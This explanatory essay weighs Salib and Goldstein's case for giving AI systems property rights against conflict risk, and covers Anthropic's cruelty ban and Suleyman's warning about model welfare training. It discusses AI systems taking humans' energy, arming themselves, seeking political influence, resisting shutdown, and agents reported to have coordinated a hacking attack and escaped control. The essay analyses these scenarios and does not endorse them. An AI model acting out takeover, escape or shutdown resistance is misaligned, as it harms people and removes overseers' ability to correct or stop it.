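An AI system that is better than humans at everything might still want to trade with them. Salib and Goldstein compare it to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI system that is short of chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers, because controlling a robot to do it would use computing time.

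But an AI system that is short of energy would gain more by taking humans' supply than by hiring them, because humans need energy to live. A system that had no shortage of anything and could defeat humans with almost no effort or losses would also have little reason to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not protect humans in either case.

### Rights also add strength

Rights that give AI systems a reason to keep the peace would also help them prepare for war. A system that earned money could buy more compute, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed to trade. In the terms of civil war research, rights might reduce the motive for conflict but increase the opportunity.

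Salib and Goldstein think that rights would still reduce the danger overall. In their model, any AI system strong enough to threaten humans, but not strong enough to ignore the costs of a war, would attack if it had no rights, so granting rights can only prevent or delay a conflict. But the model makes conflict without rights almost certain, and the conclusion could change if such a conflict were less likely. Suppose that without rights the chance of conflict is 10 per cent and humans would lose one conflict in five, which gives them a 2 per cent chance of defeat. If rights halved the chance of conflict but let AI systems grow strong enough to win four conflicts in five, the chance of defeat would double to 4 per cent.

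To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely and keep their activities private. They would also punish systems that bought weapons or political influence. Property would make these rules easier to enforce, because a court can fine a system that owns something, while one that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose. But the rules would work only as long as humans could detect violations and collect the fines.

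Another worry is that humans might be unable to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein reply that after a failed AI takeover, humans would quickly unite to override those rights. This answer weakens their main argument, because rights that humans could easily withdraw give AI systems less reason to count on thousands of future trades.

The model also treats humans as one player and AI systems as another, but an AI system with money might spend it helping one company or country against another. Rights could then strengthen some humans and their AI allies at the expense of others. That would make the division between humans and AI systems less important, but it would not necessarily bring peace.

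### The dispute over model welfare

Anthropic has taken a much smaller step than granting property rights. On 8 October 2026 it banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models, effective 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research remain acceptable. Claude can enforce the ban by ending a conversation, as some models have been able to do since August 2025, but it will not do so if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others.

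The ban restricts users but doesn't stop Anthropic from retraining Claude or shutting it down. It gives Claude no property or compute, so it hardly changes the inequality between humans and AI systems. It resembles the protections from harm that Salib and Goldstein consider too weak to prevent conflict. But Anthropic presented Claude's ability to end conversations as part of its work on the models' possible welfare, and such a measure could be worthwhile even if it made nobody safer.

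Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, thinks that concern for model welfare is dangerous. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026), written before Anthropic announced the ban, he objects mainly that the company trains Claude on a constitution that describes the model's moral status as uncertain. He argues that a system trained this way will act as if humans owe it freedoms and protections, and may become impossible to control. He points to the agents that METR investigated, which had coordinated a hacking attack in July 2026, and asks readers to imagine that these agents had also believed humans were unfairly imprisoning them.

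Suleyman also considers Anthropic's reasoning circular. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability that it is conscious at 15 to 20 per cent. Suleyman thinks such an answer is not evidence of consciousness, because a model trained to express uncertainty about its inner life will do so whether or not it has one. After the ban, he repeated his warning about control, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft will not adopt comparable measures.

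His warning fits Gurr's idea of aspirational deprivation, where hopes rise and go unmet. The warning applies more to what developers teach a model about itself than to rules for users, although a model could learn about those rules from its training data. The July attack supports him less clearly, since the agents escaped control without appearing to believe that humans had wronged them. Researchers could test his claim by training otherwise identical models with and without the passages on welfare, then comparing how they respond to shutdown.

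Suleyman says that AI systems have no preferences of their own and must stay that way, while Salib and Goldstein expect some systems to develop unwanted goals despite their developers' efforts. If developers can prevent such goals, AI systems will have no use for property, and granting it would add risk without any benefit. But if some systems develop them anyway, withholding rights will leave those systems with a strong reason to resist being shut down.
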